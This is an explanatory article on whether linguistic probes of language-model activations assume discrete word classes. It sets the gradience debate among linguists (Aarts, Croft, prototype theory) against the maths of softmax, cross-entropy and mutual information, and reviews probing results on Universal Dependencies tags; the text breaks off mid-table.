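# Do Interpretability Probes Assume Discrete Categories? Probing Language Models for Word Classes with Fuzzy Boundaries

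## Probes, part-of-speech tags and the disputed borders of word classes

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property of a text, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's internal activations. If the probe predicts well, the activations carry information about the property, even though the language model learned from text without grammatical labels. Most probes for word classes learn from data in which each word has exactly one label, such as noun, verb or adjective.

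Some linguists hold that every word in a sentence belongs to exactly one class. Others hold that a class has better and worse members, or that neighbouring classes blend into each other. Both possibilities are called *gradience*. The dispute is old and still open. ISLE's *New paper on Word Classes by John Mansfield* (2026), a research centre's notice of a new book chapter, describes word classes as a foundation of linguistic theory that most frameworks assume and many linguists have questioned. If word classes are graded but part-of-speech labels are not, it is unclear what a probe trained on those labels measures.

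### From a word to a vector

Nearly all current language models use an architecture called the Transformer. Millière (2024) explains in *Language Models as Models of Language* that the most common kind learns by predicting the next word. Given the start of a text, the model computes a probability for each possible next word. The training procedure compares this prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error, repeating the process over a vast amount of text.

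A language model first cuts the text into pieces. Many pieces are whole words, but rarer words are split up. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, for example, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". Each piece starts with a vector (a list of numbers) that is the same wherever the piece occurs. The vector then passes through a stack of *layers*, of which GPT-3 has 96. In each layer, self-attention computes a weight for each preceding piece and mixes the pieces' vectors into the current one according to those weights. Every layer produces a new vector for every position, and after a few layers the vector for "drink" in "they drink" differs from the one for "drink" in "a drink".

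A *token* is one occurrence of a word in a text, and a *type* is the word form itself, so "the dog saw the cat" has five tokens and four types. Engineers also use "token" for the pieces described above. The *representation* of a token at a given layer is the vector of activations that the language model computes for it. When a word consists of several pieces, researchers commonly represent it by the vector of the last piece or the average of the pieces' vectors.

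### Training and scoring a probe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the standard formal description. Let *f* be the language model and *x* its input, so that *f*ₗ(*x*) is the representation at layer *l*. A probe *g* maps *f*ₗ(*x*) to a predicted property *ẑ*. The researcher trains *g* on a separate annotated data set of pairs (*x*, *z*), in which *z* is the property that human annotators or an existing resource assigned. The language model's parameters stay frozen while the probe learns.

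Take the sentence "Her sister sold the paintings" from a corpus that labels "paintings" as NOUN. The researcher runs the sentence through the language model, saves the vector for "paintings" at, say, layer 12, and stores it together with the label. Doing the same for many thousands of tokens yields a table of vectors and labels. The simplest probe has one list of weights **w** and one constant *b* for each tag. For a representation **h** it computes a score for each tag *k*,

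*s*ₖ = **w**ₖ · **h** + *b*ₖ,

which is to say that it multiplies each number in the vector by the matching weight, adds up the products and adds the constant. The tag with the highest score is the prediction. Training changes the weights until the correct tag usually comes out on top. The researcher then runs the probe on held-out tokens, which played no part in training, and reports the share that it gets right. The numbers *s*ₖ, before the highest one turns into a prediction, are the *probe scores*. They matter a good deal when a word sits near a border, and accuracy discards them.

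Belinkov argues that how to interpret a probe's performance, such as 87.8, depends on what it is compared with, since even the vectors of a language model with randomised parameters carry a significant amount of information that a probe can pick up. Accuracy also does not show whether the language model uses the information to predict words. The probe and the language model are trained separately, so the probe's success establishes only a correlation between representations and labels. Millière therefore distinguishes probing from interventional studies, which change a model's internal states and observe the effect on its behaviour.

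In Belinkov's notation, the probe's performance also depends on its data set. For parts of speech, the labels in that data set come from a particular scheme with its own rules for hard cases. The dependence on the data set is easy to overlook because the labels for many properties look like plain facts about the text.

### The seventeen tags

The most widely used scheme is Universal Dependencies, a collaborative project that began in 2014 and builds treebanks (corpora in which every sentence has a grammatical analysis) for many languages using the same scheme. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), a test set derived from the project, counts 296 treebanks for 168 languages. Each word in a treebank has a label called a *part-of-speech tag*, and *Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020) lists 17 of these tags. The project's overview, *Universal POS tags*, sorts them into open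 classes, which readily admit new words, closed classes, which seldom do, and a third group for the rest.

| Group | Tags |
|---|---|
| Open classes | ADJ (adjective), ADV (adverb), INTJ (interjection), NOUN, PROPN (proper noun), VERB |
| Closed classes | ADP (adposition, e.g. a preposition), AUX (auxiliary), CCONJ (coordinating conjunction), DET (determiner), NUM (numeral), PART (particle), PRON (pronoun), SCONJ (subordinating conjunction) |
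| Other | PUNCT (punctuation), SYM (symbol), X (anything else) |

Annotators may not add tags to the list, though a language need not use all of them, and each word gets one tag. Annotators record finer distinctions, such as tense, number and case, in a second layer called *features*.

The Universal Dependencies guidelines recognise that some words fit two tags. The page for the *VERB* tag notes that participles may share properties with adjectives, gerunds and infinitives with nouns, and converbs (verb forms that work as adverbial modifiers) with adverbs, and it leaves the choice of tag to language and context. For example, Nivre and colleagues tag the Czech passive participle ADJ because it is more like an adjective, though it has both adjectival and verbal features. The corpus records only the label ADJ, which the Czech word for "green" also receives, so a probe trained on the tags has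 no access to this judgement of degree.

### Four uses of "painting"

English words in *-ing* are the standard illustration of gradience because they range from plain noun to plain verb, as in "his paintings", "his painting of the house", "his painting the house" and "he is painting the house". The second phrase here means the activity, as in "his painting of the house took a week", not a picture of the house.

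Linguists classify such forms by testing their *distribution*, meaning which other words and endings they can combine with. Nouns take a plural ending, an article and a possessive. Verbs take a direct object without "of", and they take adverbs such as "carefully" where nouns take adjectives such as "careful".

| Phrase | Plural | Article | Possessive | Direct object | Adverb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
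| his paintings | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| his painting of the house (activity) | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| his painting the house | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| he is painting the house | no | no | no | yes | yes |

When "painting" is followed by "of", it can take "the" and an adjective, as in "the painting of the house took a week" and "his careful painting of the house". When it has a direct object, it takes an adverb instead, as in "his carefully painting the house", and cannot follow "the", so "the painting the house took a week" is ungrammatical. The plural "his paintings of the house" refers to pictures rather than the activity. "His painting the house" differs from the verb phrase in "he is painting the house" because it has a possessive and can be the subject of a sentence, like an ordinary noun phrase ("his painting the house surprised everyone").

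The phrases lose noun properties and gain verb properties as one moves down the table, but not at an even rate. Three of the five answers flip between the second phrase and the third, and a linguist who believes in sharp borders would put the border there. Universal Dependencies puts it there too. Its English page for *VerbForm* tags "opening" in "the opening of the store was delayed" as a noun, and "keeping" in "keeping most of his money" as a verb with the feature value *gerund*, which it defines as a verb form that shares properties of verbs and nouns. The feature thus preserves some of what the tag leaves out, but not reliably across languages, because the general *VerbForm* page discourages the gerund value on the grounds that the term is confusing. A researcher who trains a probe on tags alone loses the feature even where it is annotated.

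The middle of the series also raises a practical difficulty, because the second and third phrases are identical up to and including the word "painting". A model that predicts the next word computes each vector from only the current and preceding words. If the earlier text is also the same, "painting" has the same vector in both phrases at every layer, and no probe can distinguish the phrases at that point. The researcher has to take the vector from a later position in the phrase or use a model such as BERT, an earlier Transformer that computes each vector from the words on both sides.

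### Borderline tokens and ambiguous words

"Painting" in "his painting the house" is a *borderline token*, a single word in a single context that shows properties of two classes at once. "Drink" is instead an *ambiguous word*, a type that occurs in two classes but whose individual tokens clearly belong to one or the other. It is a noun by every test in "she bought a drink" and a verb by every test in "they drink coffee". Levshina (2023) gives the example of "play", which belongs to a mixed noun-verb class if one classifies dictionary words but is either a noun or a verb in a particular sentence. Part-of-speech tagging classifies tokens in context, so "play" is in principle no harder to tag than any other word whose context makes its class clear.

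Older methods could not distinguish a word that has uses in two classes from a word whose individual uses fall between them. Word2Vec, an influential 2013 technique, produced what Millière calls static vectors, one for each type regardless of context. A static vector for "drink" represents both the noun and the verb, so it may well fall between the two classes even if no actual use of the word does. Averaging a modern model's representations of all tokens of a type creates the same problem. A finding that some word lies halfway between nouns and verbs is evidence of gradience only if it concerns single tokens in contexts that make the intended reading clear. In "I admire his painting", the speaker may mean a canvas or a skill, so an intermediate score for "painting" could reflect ambiguity between two clear-cut readings.

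### Sharp borders

The view that every word in context has exactly one class grew out of criticism of school grammar. Hollmann (2019), in *Word classes*, traces this criticism to the American linguist Leonard Bloomfield, whose followers wanted to define classes by distribution instead of meaning (a noun names a person, place or thing). Much of generative grammar, founded by Noam Chomsky, still treats class membership as all-or-nothing. Denison, who admits to risking a caricature, sums up the assumption as "an item either is a noun or it isn't".

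Gerunds can be reconciled with sharp boundaries between word classes. According to *English ing clauses and their problems*, linguists have traditionally seen the gerund as a clause on the inside and a noun phrase on the outside. On that analysis, "painting" in "his painting the house" is a verb, which takes an object and can be modified by adverbs, while the larger phrase behaves like a noun. No single word has to be both noun and verb, but the grammar needs a special rule that lets a phrase headed by a verb appear where noun phrases do and take a possessive.

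Gradience in present-day word classes could be the trace of slow change in the past, but the historical record can be read as showing either gradual or abrupt change. Fanego's *On reanalysis and actualization in syntactic change* shows that the gerund started as an abstract noun of action and later acquired verbal properties, such as the direct object in "by writing a letter". But on her account, the change went through patterns that had become structurally ambiguous by Early Middle English, and a pattern can have two possible analyses even if both are discrete. *Syntactic change* argues that syntactic change is discrete and abrupt, against functional linguists who think categories evolve gradually.

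### Prototypes

A second group of linguists draws on research into human categorisation, in which people treat a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin. On the prototype view, a word class has a centre of best examples, and other words belong to the class because they resemble them. *The Non-autonomy of Syntax* links this centre to meaning. It argues that distribution alone is not enough to identify a category, that the distribution of the prototypical members is what matters, and that prototypical nouns denote concrete, discrete and stable things. "Paintings" fits that description. In "his painting of the house", "painting" denotes an activity that is neither concrete nor stable, and the word cannot be made plural in this use.

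This account is attractive because it explains why the tests tend to agree on "table" and give conflicting results for "painting". The tag definitions partly reflect it, since Universal Dependencies describes verbs as words that *typically* signal events and actions. Its weakness is that a poor example of a category is not obviously a partial member. A penguin is an atypical bird but still a bird, and someone who believes word classes have sharp borders can accept every observation about typicality while denying that it affects membership.

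### Aarts and Croft

The linguist Bas Aarts built that distinction into a theory with two kinds of gradience. *Subsective gradience* occurs within one class, when some members have more of its properties than others. "Happy" can stand before a noun or after "is", and it takes "very"; "utter" can only stand before a noun ("an utter fool", but not "the fool is utter"), so it is a less typical adjective, but still an adjective. *Intersective gradience* occurs between two classes, when an item has properties of both. Aarts accepts that both kinds are real but considers the second rarer than people often claim. He keeps the borders between classes sharp by assigning an item with mixed properties to the class for which there is more evidence. Times Higher Education's *Syntactic Gradience* (2008), a review of his book, describes the method as weighing the evidence when the criteria conflict.

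The simplest way to weigh the tests is to count how many noun tests (*n*) and verb tests (*v*) a token passes. If both counts are above zero, the token shows intersective gradience, and it is a noun if *n* > *v* and a verb if *v* > *n*. The table above has three noun tests and two verb tests. "Paintings" in "his paintings" scores 3 to 0, and "painting" in "his painting of the house" scores 2 to 0. Both are nouns, but the second is a less typical one, which is subsective gradience. In "his painting the house", "painting" scores 1 to 2, so it is a verb with one noun property.

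That last result depends on which tests are counted. Without the adverb test the score is 1 to 1. With all five tests and a sixth, whether the phrase can be the subject of a sentence, it is 2 to 2. William Croft, an American linguist who compares languages, raised this kind of objection to Aarts in 2007. Croft argues that constructions differ in which words they admit, and that no prior principle decides which constructions should define the classes. He therefore abandons the classes in his own theory, Radical Construction Grammar. It has one category for words that can take a plural ending, another for words that can follow an article, and another for words that can take a direct object. Each category may have a sharp border, but they overlap in many ways and do not form a small set of classes with every word in one of them.

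Aarts's answer, *In defence of distributional analysis, pace Croft* (2007), leaves aside the merits of Croft's theory and argues only that distributional analysis is less flawed than Croft suggests. Both linguists use the same tests and allow sharp borders somewhere, but they disagree about whether the results should be summed into a class. Croft explains why grammarians keep finding nouns and verbs in language after language by appealing to universals, which are regularities across languages that limit how distributions vary without putting noun or verb classes into the grammar of any one language. Croft (2023) goes further and treats a word class as a population, a historically connected set of uses in one language, which therefore cannot be used to compare languages.

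This fits poorly with a universal list of 17 tags, but Croft has not rejected the project that maintains it. The University of New Mexico's list of his publications includes a 2024 paper, written with Nivre and others, on adding annotations for constructions to Universal Dependencies. Such annotations would let a researcher check which constructions a token occurs in, as well as its tag.

The four views predict different probe results for "painting" in "his painting the house". If the borders are sharp and the word is a verb, its representation should group with those of other verbs, and a middling probe score would point to noise or a fault in the probe. On the prototype view, the score should fall with distance from the best examples, so a middling score would be correct. On Aarts's view, scores should vary within each class but still show a border between classes. If Croft is right, there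 may be no single scale from noun to verb, only separate properties (takes an article, takes an object) that usually occur together but do not here. Whichever view is right, a probe trained in the usual way outputs one of the seventeen tags for this token, most likely VERB. The tag alone cannot show which view best fits the representations, and it is still unclear how much of the answer comes from the language model and how much from the probe's design.

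## Which parts of a probe assume discrete classes

Training and scoring a standard tag probe takes four steps. The researcher fixes a list of tags, the probe converts its scores into a probability for each tag, training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, and the researcher counts how often the most probable tag matches the corpus. Only the list of tags and the final count limit each token to exactly one right answer. The probabilities and the loss can also be used for tokens that annotators label in more than one way.

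The question applies to many studies because researchers probe for part of speech so often. *Holmes*, a benchmark of linguistic competence, draws on a review of more than 270 probing studies and reports that part of speech is the only task researchers have tried on more than 20% of the models.

### The list of tags

When a corpus tags "painting" as VERB, the training program stores the label as a row of numbers, with a 1 for VERB and a 0 for every other tag. This format, called a *hard label*, can't record that a word is mostly a verb but partly a noun, or that some tags are more alike than others. AUX is as far from VERB as PUNCT is, although auxiliaries such as "has" share most of their grammar with other verbs.

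Belinkov lists having to define a property in advance among the limitations of probing. This restricts researchers to existing annotated data sets and to the properties they expect to matter, which can bias their conclusions. For example, a word-class probe with seventeen outputs cannot assign gerunds to an eighteenth class or show that two of its seventeen classes are really one.

Exclusive tags are a design choice, however. *What do you learn from context?* (2019) probes for part of speech and several other kinds of sentence structure using a *multi-label* target, in which each label is a separate yes-or-no question. A token could in principle get a yes for both NOUN and VERB. But the paper's part-of-speech example still has a single label, a noun tag for "brand" in "a global brand". A probe trained only on tokens with one label is unlikely to predict two, so allowing several labels does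 not help much while the annotation stays exclusive.

### From scores to probabilities

With only two tags, the usual probe is logistic regression. It computes one score, **w** · **h** + *b*, and converts it into a probability:

*q*(VERB | **h**) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w** · **h** + *b*))).

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. The curve is smooth, so the formula never puts a token wholly in one class.

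With more tags, the *softmax* function does the same job. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

*q*(*k* | **h**) = exp(*s*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ).

Suppose there are three tags, and "painting" in "his painting the house" has a score of 2.0 for NOUN, 2.4 for VERB and −1.0 for ADJ. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 0.39, 0.59 and 0.02. With two tags, softmax reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the two scores.

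Softmax does make the classes weakly exclusive, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Raising the probability of VERB lowers the combined probability of the other tags. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to all three scores above would leave the probabilities unchanged. The probabilities therefore can't distinguish a token that fits two classes well from one that fits both badly. If the scores followed Aarts's counts of noun and verb tests, a word that passed two of each and a word that passed none of either would get the same probabilities. Separate yes-or-no outputs would distinguish the two words.

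Under the formula, 0.59 is the probability the probe assigns to the corpus having the tag VERB for this token. Whether it also reflects a degree of membership, so that the token is "59% verb", depends on why the corpus might have one tag or the other.

### The cross-entropy loss

Training needs a measure of how bad the current predictions are. For *N* training tokens with tags *t*ᵢ and representations **h**ᵢ, the cross-entropy loss is

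*L* = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log₂ *q*(*t*ᵢ | **h**ᵢ).

With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A token's loss is 0 if the probe gave its tag a probability of 1, 1 bit at a probability of 0.5, and 6.6 bits at 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

Now take a group of tokens with nearly identical representations, and suppose that annotators tagged a share *p* of them VERB and the rest NOUN. The probe has to give them all about the same probability *q* of being VERB, and its average loss on the group is

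−*p* log₂ *q* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *q*).

Setting the derivative with respect to *q* to zero gives *p*/*q* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which holds only when *q* = *p*. The loss is therefore lowest when the probe predicts the proportions in the corpus. If 70% of the tokens have the tag VERB, a prediction of 0.7 costs 0.88 bits per token, a prediction of 0.5 costs 1 bit, and a near-certain 0.99 costs 2 bits. A probe that trains on a graded pattern of labels will learn a graded response, even though every single label is hard. (Soft labels, which spread probability over several tags, put the proportions into the data directly.)

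This depends on annotators' labels varying. When annotators follow a strict guideline, *p* is 0 or 1 everywhere, and the loss keeps falling as the predictions approach 0 and 1. If some linear boundary separates the tags perfectly, doubling all the weights always lowers the loss, so the smooth curve steepens towards a step. In practice, researchers prevent this by penalising large weights or stopping training early. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (Starace, Papakostas and colleagues, 2023) does both. A middling probability from a probe trained on consistent labels may therefore reflect when training stopped more than it reflects the token.

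### Accuracy

Accuracy measures only whether the most probable tag is correct, not how probable it is. A prediction counts as correct whether the right tag has a probability of 0.59 or 0.99, but as wrong if the right tag has 0.49 and another has 0.51. Labelling an auxiliary as a verb also lowers accuracy as much as labelling it as a comma.

When annotators label tokens VERB 70% of the time and choose another class 30% of the time, a probe also loses accuracy even if it correctly assigns VERB a probability of 0.7. Always choosing VERB gives the highest possible accuracy on these tokens, but it still counts as an error on three in ten.

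### Clusters and a continuum

An invented example illustrates what accuracy can and cannot detect. Two language models each represent a token as a single number, low for nouns and high for verbs. In model A, half the tokens are tightly clustered at −1 and the other half at +1. In model B, the tokens are spread evenly from −1 to +1. By any reasonable standard, only model A has discrete classes.

If the corpus tags every token below 0 as NOUN and every token above 0 as VERB, a probe with a threshold at 0 scores 100% on both models, and its loss can be made arbitrarily close to zero on both. Neither accuracy nor loss can therefore distinguish the two models.

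Suppose next that annotators cannot decide about tokens between −0.2 and 0.2 and flip a coin for each. Model A has no tokens there, so nothing changes. In model B, the band is 0.4 wide on a line of length 2, so it contains 20% of the tokens. The best possible probe gets half of these wrong, so its accuracy falls to 90%. Its loss is lowest when it predicts 0.5 inside the band, which gives a loss of 1 bit for each token there and 0 for the others, or 0.2 bits per token on average.

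Finally, the annotation project may issue a guideline to label every token in the band as VERB. The border then moves to −0.2, the probe's threshold shifts to match, and accuracy on model B returns to 100%.

| Labels between −0.2 and 0.2 | Best accuracy, model A | Best accuracy, model B | Lowest loss, model A | Lowest loss, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag switches at 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
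| Coin flip | 100% | 90% | 0 bits | 0.2 bits |
| All VERB | 100% | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The guideline removes signs of the continuum from the probe's training labels but does not change model B. Large annotation projects write guidelines to make annotators agree, so a well-run corpus is more like the last row of the table than the middle one. As annotation becomes more consistent, which is the usual standard of quality, a probe trained on it can reveal less about borderline tokens.

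The loss also depends on which curves the probe can fit. A probe can reach 0.2 bits only if it can output a flat 0.5 across the band and jump to 0 or 1 at the edges. Logistic regression can only fit an S-shaped curve. Its best curve here has a slope of about 9 and a loss of about 0.26 bits, and it gives a probability of 0.71 at 0.1, where the true proportion is 0.5. The curve's gradual rise from noun to verb inside the band comes from the logistic formula, since the invented annotators treated all of those tokens alike.

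The loss can differ between cases where accuracy is the same. If careless annotators flipped a coin to label a random 20% of all tokens in model A, accuracy would fall to 90%, as in model B with undecided annotators. But the representations would not show which tokens were affected, so the probe's best prediction would be 0.9 for every token in the verb cluster and 0.1 for every token in the noun cluster, giving a loss of 0.47 bits. The lower loss of 0.2 bits in model B suggests that the disputed tokens occupy a separate region of the representation space.

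Even so, tokens that sit apart from both classes need not form a continuum. Suppose model C has three tight clusters: 40% of the tokens at −1, 20% at 0 and 40% at +1. If annotators flip a coin for the middle cluster, the best accuracy is again 90% and the lowest loss again 0.2 bits. Model C has a discrete third class, perhaps of gerunds, that the tag list lacks, but neither figure distinguishes it from model B. A histogram of the positions would. Real representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a researcher can only draw a histogram along a chosen direction. Training picks the probe's direction to separate the tags, so a gap between two humps along that direction may be partly due to the tags, at least among the training tokens.

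### Probing as an estimate of information

There is a more formal account of what a probe measures. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define probing as estimating the *mutual information* between representations and labels. Let *T* be the tag of a token and *R* its representation. The entropy *H*(*T*) is the average uncertainty about a token's tag, in bits, for someone who knows only how frequent each tag is. The conditional entropy *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known as well. Mutual information is the difference:

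*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*).

No one can compute *H*(*T* | *R*) directly, because it requires the true probability of each tag given each representation. A probe approximates that probability, as *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) also explains. The probe's cross-entropy equals *H*(*T* | *R*) plus a term that measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. That term is never negative, so the cross-entropy is at least *H*(*T* | *R*), and *H*(*T*) minus the cross-entropy is a lower bound on the mutual information.

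Pimentel and colleagues estimate *H*(*T*) at 3.61 bits for the English treebank in their experiments. Their probes on multilingual BERT reduce the uncertainty to 0.23 bits, so the representations supply about 94% of the information needed to choose the tag. But probes on fastText, whose vectors are static like Word2Vec's, reduce it to 0.39 bits. The gain from context is therefore 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of *H*(*T*), and BERT does better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages tested. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the part of speech of most words is not very ambiguous and that tagging is not a very informative probing task.

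This is a serious problem for studying gradience, because most of a probe's score comes from tokens like "table" and "the", whose form nearly determines their class. Borderline tokens contribute little to a corpus-wide average, so a probe could handle them in almost any way without changing the score much. The remaining 0.23 bits aren't a pure measure of doubt either, since they mix inconsistent tagging with the probe's own shortcomings.

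Unlike accuracy, mutual information uses the full probabilities, and its definition does not require each token to have one true tag. But it still measures the relation between representations and a given set of labels. For the same representations in model B, the mutual information is 1 bit if the tag switches at 0, 0.8 bits if annotators flip coins in the middle band, and 0.97 bits if the guideline assigns the band to VERB (the tags are then split 40 to 60, which lowers *H*(*T*) slightly). One could also measure the mutual information between representations and the label "begins with a letter from A to M". It might be high, but that would not show that the language model sorts words into the two halves of the alphabet.

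Pimentel and colleagues extend this point with a short proof. They assume that BERT gives every token in every sentence a slightly different vector, so that one could in principle recover the sentence from the vector. Processing a sentence cannot add information about its tags, and if the sentence can be recovered, no information has been lost. The vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does, for any model that meets the assumption and any set of tags. A perfect probe would measure how far sentences determine tags, which is a fact about the language and its annotation, and would reveal nothing about the representations.

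On this argument, the true value of *H*(*T* | *R*) for "painting" in "his painting the house" is the uncertainty about the tag that remains after reading the sentence. A strict annotation guideline reduces it to zero, and using two annotators from rival schools of grammar raises it, even though the language model is unchanged. The assumption fails for models that process text from left to right, where "painting" can have the same vector before "of" as before "the". A probe on that vector should split its probability between NOUN and VERB, even if the tag is clear once either continuation is read.

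Pimentel and colleagues accept that perfect probes do not exist and that some representations make a property easier to extract than others. They recommend that future work define this ease of extraction properly. Ease of extraction is a more promising measure of the model than the amount of information, because it depends on how the representations are arranged. They also recommend using the best-performing probe, however complex, but this is less helpful for studying categories. A very flexible probe can fit whatever border the guideline sets, even if the language model groups words differently. A linear probe can only fit a flat boundary, so its failures give at least some information about how the representations are arranged.

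### What standard probes have found

Probes in this standard form continue to tag words accurately. Starace and colleagues trained a small neural network with 17 outputs on representations from RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, using an English treebank from Universal Dependencies. The network tagged 95.6% of words correctly. With XLM-R, RoBERTa's multilingual counterpart, accuracy was 95.5% for English, 97.4% for Italian and 97.9% for Greek. On a control task with random labels, a probe of the same design reached 63% by memorising word types, about 33 points below its score on the real tags.

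Two probes with the same 95.6% accuracy can make very different errors. If 8.8% of the corpus were borderline, a probe would reach this score by tagging every clear token correctly and guessing between two tags for every borderline one. Another probe could reach it by tagging all the borderline tokens correctly but mistagging some rare words and typing errors.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2026) probed 25 models, from BERT Base to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B, in six languages. It tested for lexical identity (which word a token is a form of) and inflectional features (the kind of information that endings such as the plural "-s" convey). Linear probes could recover inflectional features throughout each model. Lexical identity was prominent in early layers and grew weaker in later ones.

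The finding holds across 25 models, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of BERT, but it concerns linear boundaries, which models A and B both have. Inflection is also an easier case than word class because people seldom dispute whether a noun is singular or plural. Success with inflection therefore does not show that a probe would succeed at the border between nouns and verbs.

One of Li and Subramani's results shows that the arrangement of representations can change in a way that matters for intervention without lowering probe accuracy. Some models compress their middle-layer representations into far fewer dimensions than the vectors have room for. In those layers, *steering* (changing a model's activations to change its output) became less effective, while probe accuracy stayed high.

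Starace and colleagues tested more directly whether the model encodes related tags together. They averaged the representations of the words that the probe tagged AUX, subtracted this average from the representations of verbs, and ran the probe again. If the model encoded the two tags independently, the subtraction should not have reduced accuracy on verbs, but accuracy fell by 53% relative to its original level. Subtracting the verb average from auxiliaries lowered their accuracy by only 11%, and subtracting random vectors made little difference to any tag. Starace and colleagues suggest that the overlap arises because auxiliaries are themselves verbs and modify other verbs, a dependence that need not be equally strong in both directions.

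The 53% may overstate the typical effect, because Starace and colleagues chose the layer partly for its sensitivity, keeping the one among their most accurate set-ups in which subtracting a tag's own average did the most damage. The contrast between related and unrelated tags is more informative, because it means that a flat list of seventeen tags, which treats AUX and VERB as no closer than any other pair, poorly describes how RoBERTa represents them.

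Two classes can share encoding without gradience between them. Suppose that every verb sits at the point (5, 1), every auxiliary at (5, −1) and every noun at (0, 1). Subtracting the auxiliary average moves the verbs to (0, 2), close to the nouns, so a probe would mistag them all. Verbs and auxiliaries share a large component, yet no token lies between the clusters. A claim about gradience concerns individual tokens near the border, but the experiment compares class averages.

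### The tags as a measuring scale

Researchers who use hard tags can reasonably say that the tags are only a measurement scale and imply no belief in discrete categories. A meteorologist who records whether each day was above or below freezing does not think that there are only two temperatures. People who build probes also do not necessarily assume that linguistic properties are discrete in a model's representations. Pimentel and colleagues note that many suspect these representations encode "a continuous analogue of discrete linguistic properties".

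The defence holds as long as the conclusion is about the tags. A small probe can recover 95.6% of Universal Dependencies tags from RoBERTa, which is true whatever nouns and verbs turn out to be and useful to anyone building a tagger. The defence also mostly holds for comparisons, such as between two layers of a model, if the corpus, tags and probe stay the same. Belinkov likewise considers relative claims about a property's extractability much safer than absolute claims about the quality of representations.

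Small differences, such as the 0.1 percentage points between RoBERTa and XLM-R on the same English treebank, are an exception. Suppose verbal gerunds such as "painting" in "his painting the house" made up 1% of the words, and one of two models grouped them with nouns while the other followed the guideline. A simple probe could then score the second model up to a point higher, although linguists disagree about which grouping is better. For comparisons this close, the researcher has to check whether the models differ on clear tokens or only on disputed ones.

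The defence fails when someone cites high accuracy as evidence that the language model itself has discrete nouns and verbs. A meteorologist who can predict very accurately whether tomorrow will be above freezing has not shown that weather comes in two kinds. High accuracy also doesn't show that the border set in a guideline is in the right place. In model B, a probe scores 100% with the border at 0 or at −0.2, and would do so with it anywhere else along the line.

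## Choosing labels for a category with borderline members

A probe learns the category boundary set by its training labels, which in most corpora annotators assign by following written guidelines. A researcher who suspects that a category is graded can keep these hard labels and study the words that fit them badly, record how often annotators disagree, or replace the class with several separate properties. A probe's score estimates whatever the labels record, so this choice affects what the score means.

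### Rules for hard cases

The Penn Treebank, an English corpus that predates Universal Dependencies, has 36 word tags. Most of its manual, Santorini's *Part-of-Speech Tagging Guidelines for the Penn Treebank Project* (1990), covers tags that annotators confuse. Participles are among the hardest cases. A word is an adjective if "very" can precede it, and a past participle (a verb form) if a phrase with "by" can follow it. "Surprised" in "he was very surprised by her remarks" passes both tests, but Santorini gives the "very" test priority, so it is an adjective. "Invited" in "he was invited by some friends of hers" is a participle.

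A rule that gave the "by" test priority would be just as easy to follow and would reverse the tag of "surprised". A probe that tags such tokens correctly has learned which test takes priority. The representations only need to encode both properties, because the probe can learn that ranking entirely from the labels.

Universal Dependencies has a different kind of rule for verbs that are turning into prepositions. "Following" in "following the meeting" does the same job as "during" in "during the meeting", but annotators tag "following" VERB because English still has the verb "follow". They treat "concerning", "regarding" and "given" the same way. They tag "during" ADP because the verb it comes from, "dure", has died out. Only the syntactic relation, which annotators record separately, shows that "following" works as a preposition here. A probe can reproduce these tags by recognising individual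 words, without any information about how far each has moved from verb to preposition.

Some rules depend even less on how a word behaves in its sentence. Penn annotators tag "income-tax" in "income-tax return" as an adjective but "income" and "tax" in "income tax return" as nouns, so the tag depends on the hyphen. Words such as "before" and "after" can introduce either a noun phrase or a clause. If one of these functions is clearly dominant, Universal Dependencies annotators use the tag for that function every time the word occurs, so the tag of one token depends on how people use the word elsewhere.

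Santorini's manual lets annotators record doubt by joining two tags with a vertical slash, but they hardly ever did so. *Fuzzy Boundaries* (Silai, 2026), a study of overlapping tags in French and Chinese, cites a figure of 0.01% of tokens. One of the manual's examples is "entertaining" in "the Duchess was entertaining last night", which is an adjective if she was amusing and a participle if she had guests. This is ambiguity rather than gradience, because the two meanings are distinct. Another example, "anchoring devices", comes closer to gradience, because "devices that anchor" and "devices for anchoring" hardly differ in meaning.

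### Words that fit their hard label badly

Researchers can still use hard labels to find possible borderline words by checking which words a probe gets wrong. Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid (2016), in *Redefining part-of-speech classes with distributional semantic models*, did this with the British National Corpus, about 98 million automatically tagged words of English. They attached each word's tag to its dictionary form, so that "love" the noun and "love" the verb counted as different words, and trained one static vector for each with Word2Vec's method. They trained logistic regression to predict 16 tags from the vectors of the 10,000 most frequent words.

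Kutuzov and colleagues repeatedly trained the probe on part of these words and tested it on the rest, and it was 98% accurate. On 17,000 rarer words, it mistagged 1,741, or about 10%. The researchers set aside the foreign words and typing errors and looked for patterns in the remaining 1,558 mistagged words. The table gives some of the larger groups and the researchers' explanations for them.

| Corpus tag | Probe's tag | Words | Examples | Explanation |
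|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper noun | Noun | 347 | Stonehenge, Luftwaffe | Too few occurrences; probably used with "the" |
| Adjective | Noun | 313 | white-collar | Both classes can modify nouns |
| Noun | Adjective | 190 | starboard, hypertext | Both classes can modify nouns |
| Verb | Adjective | 57 | overgrow, disillusion | Mostly used as passive participles |
| Noun | Numeral | 55 | £70, 33% | Inconsistent tagging of amounts |
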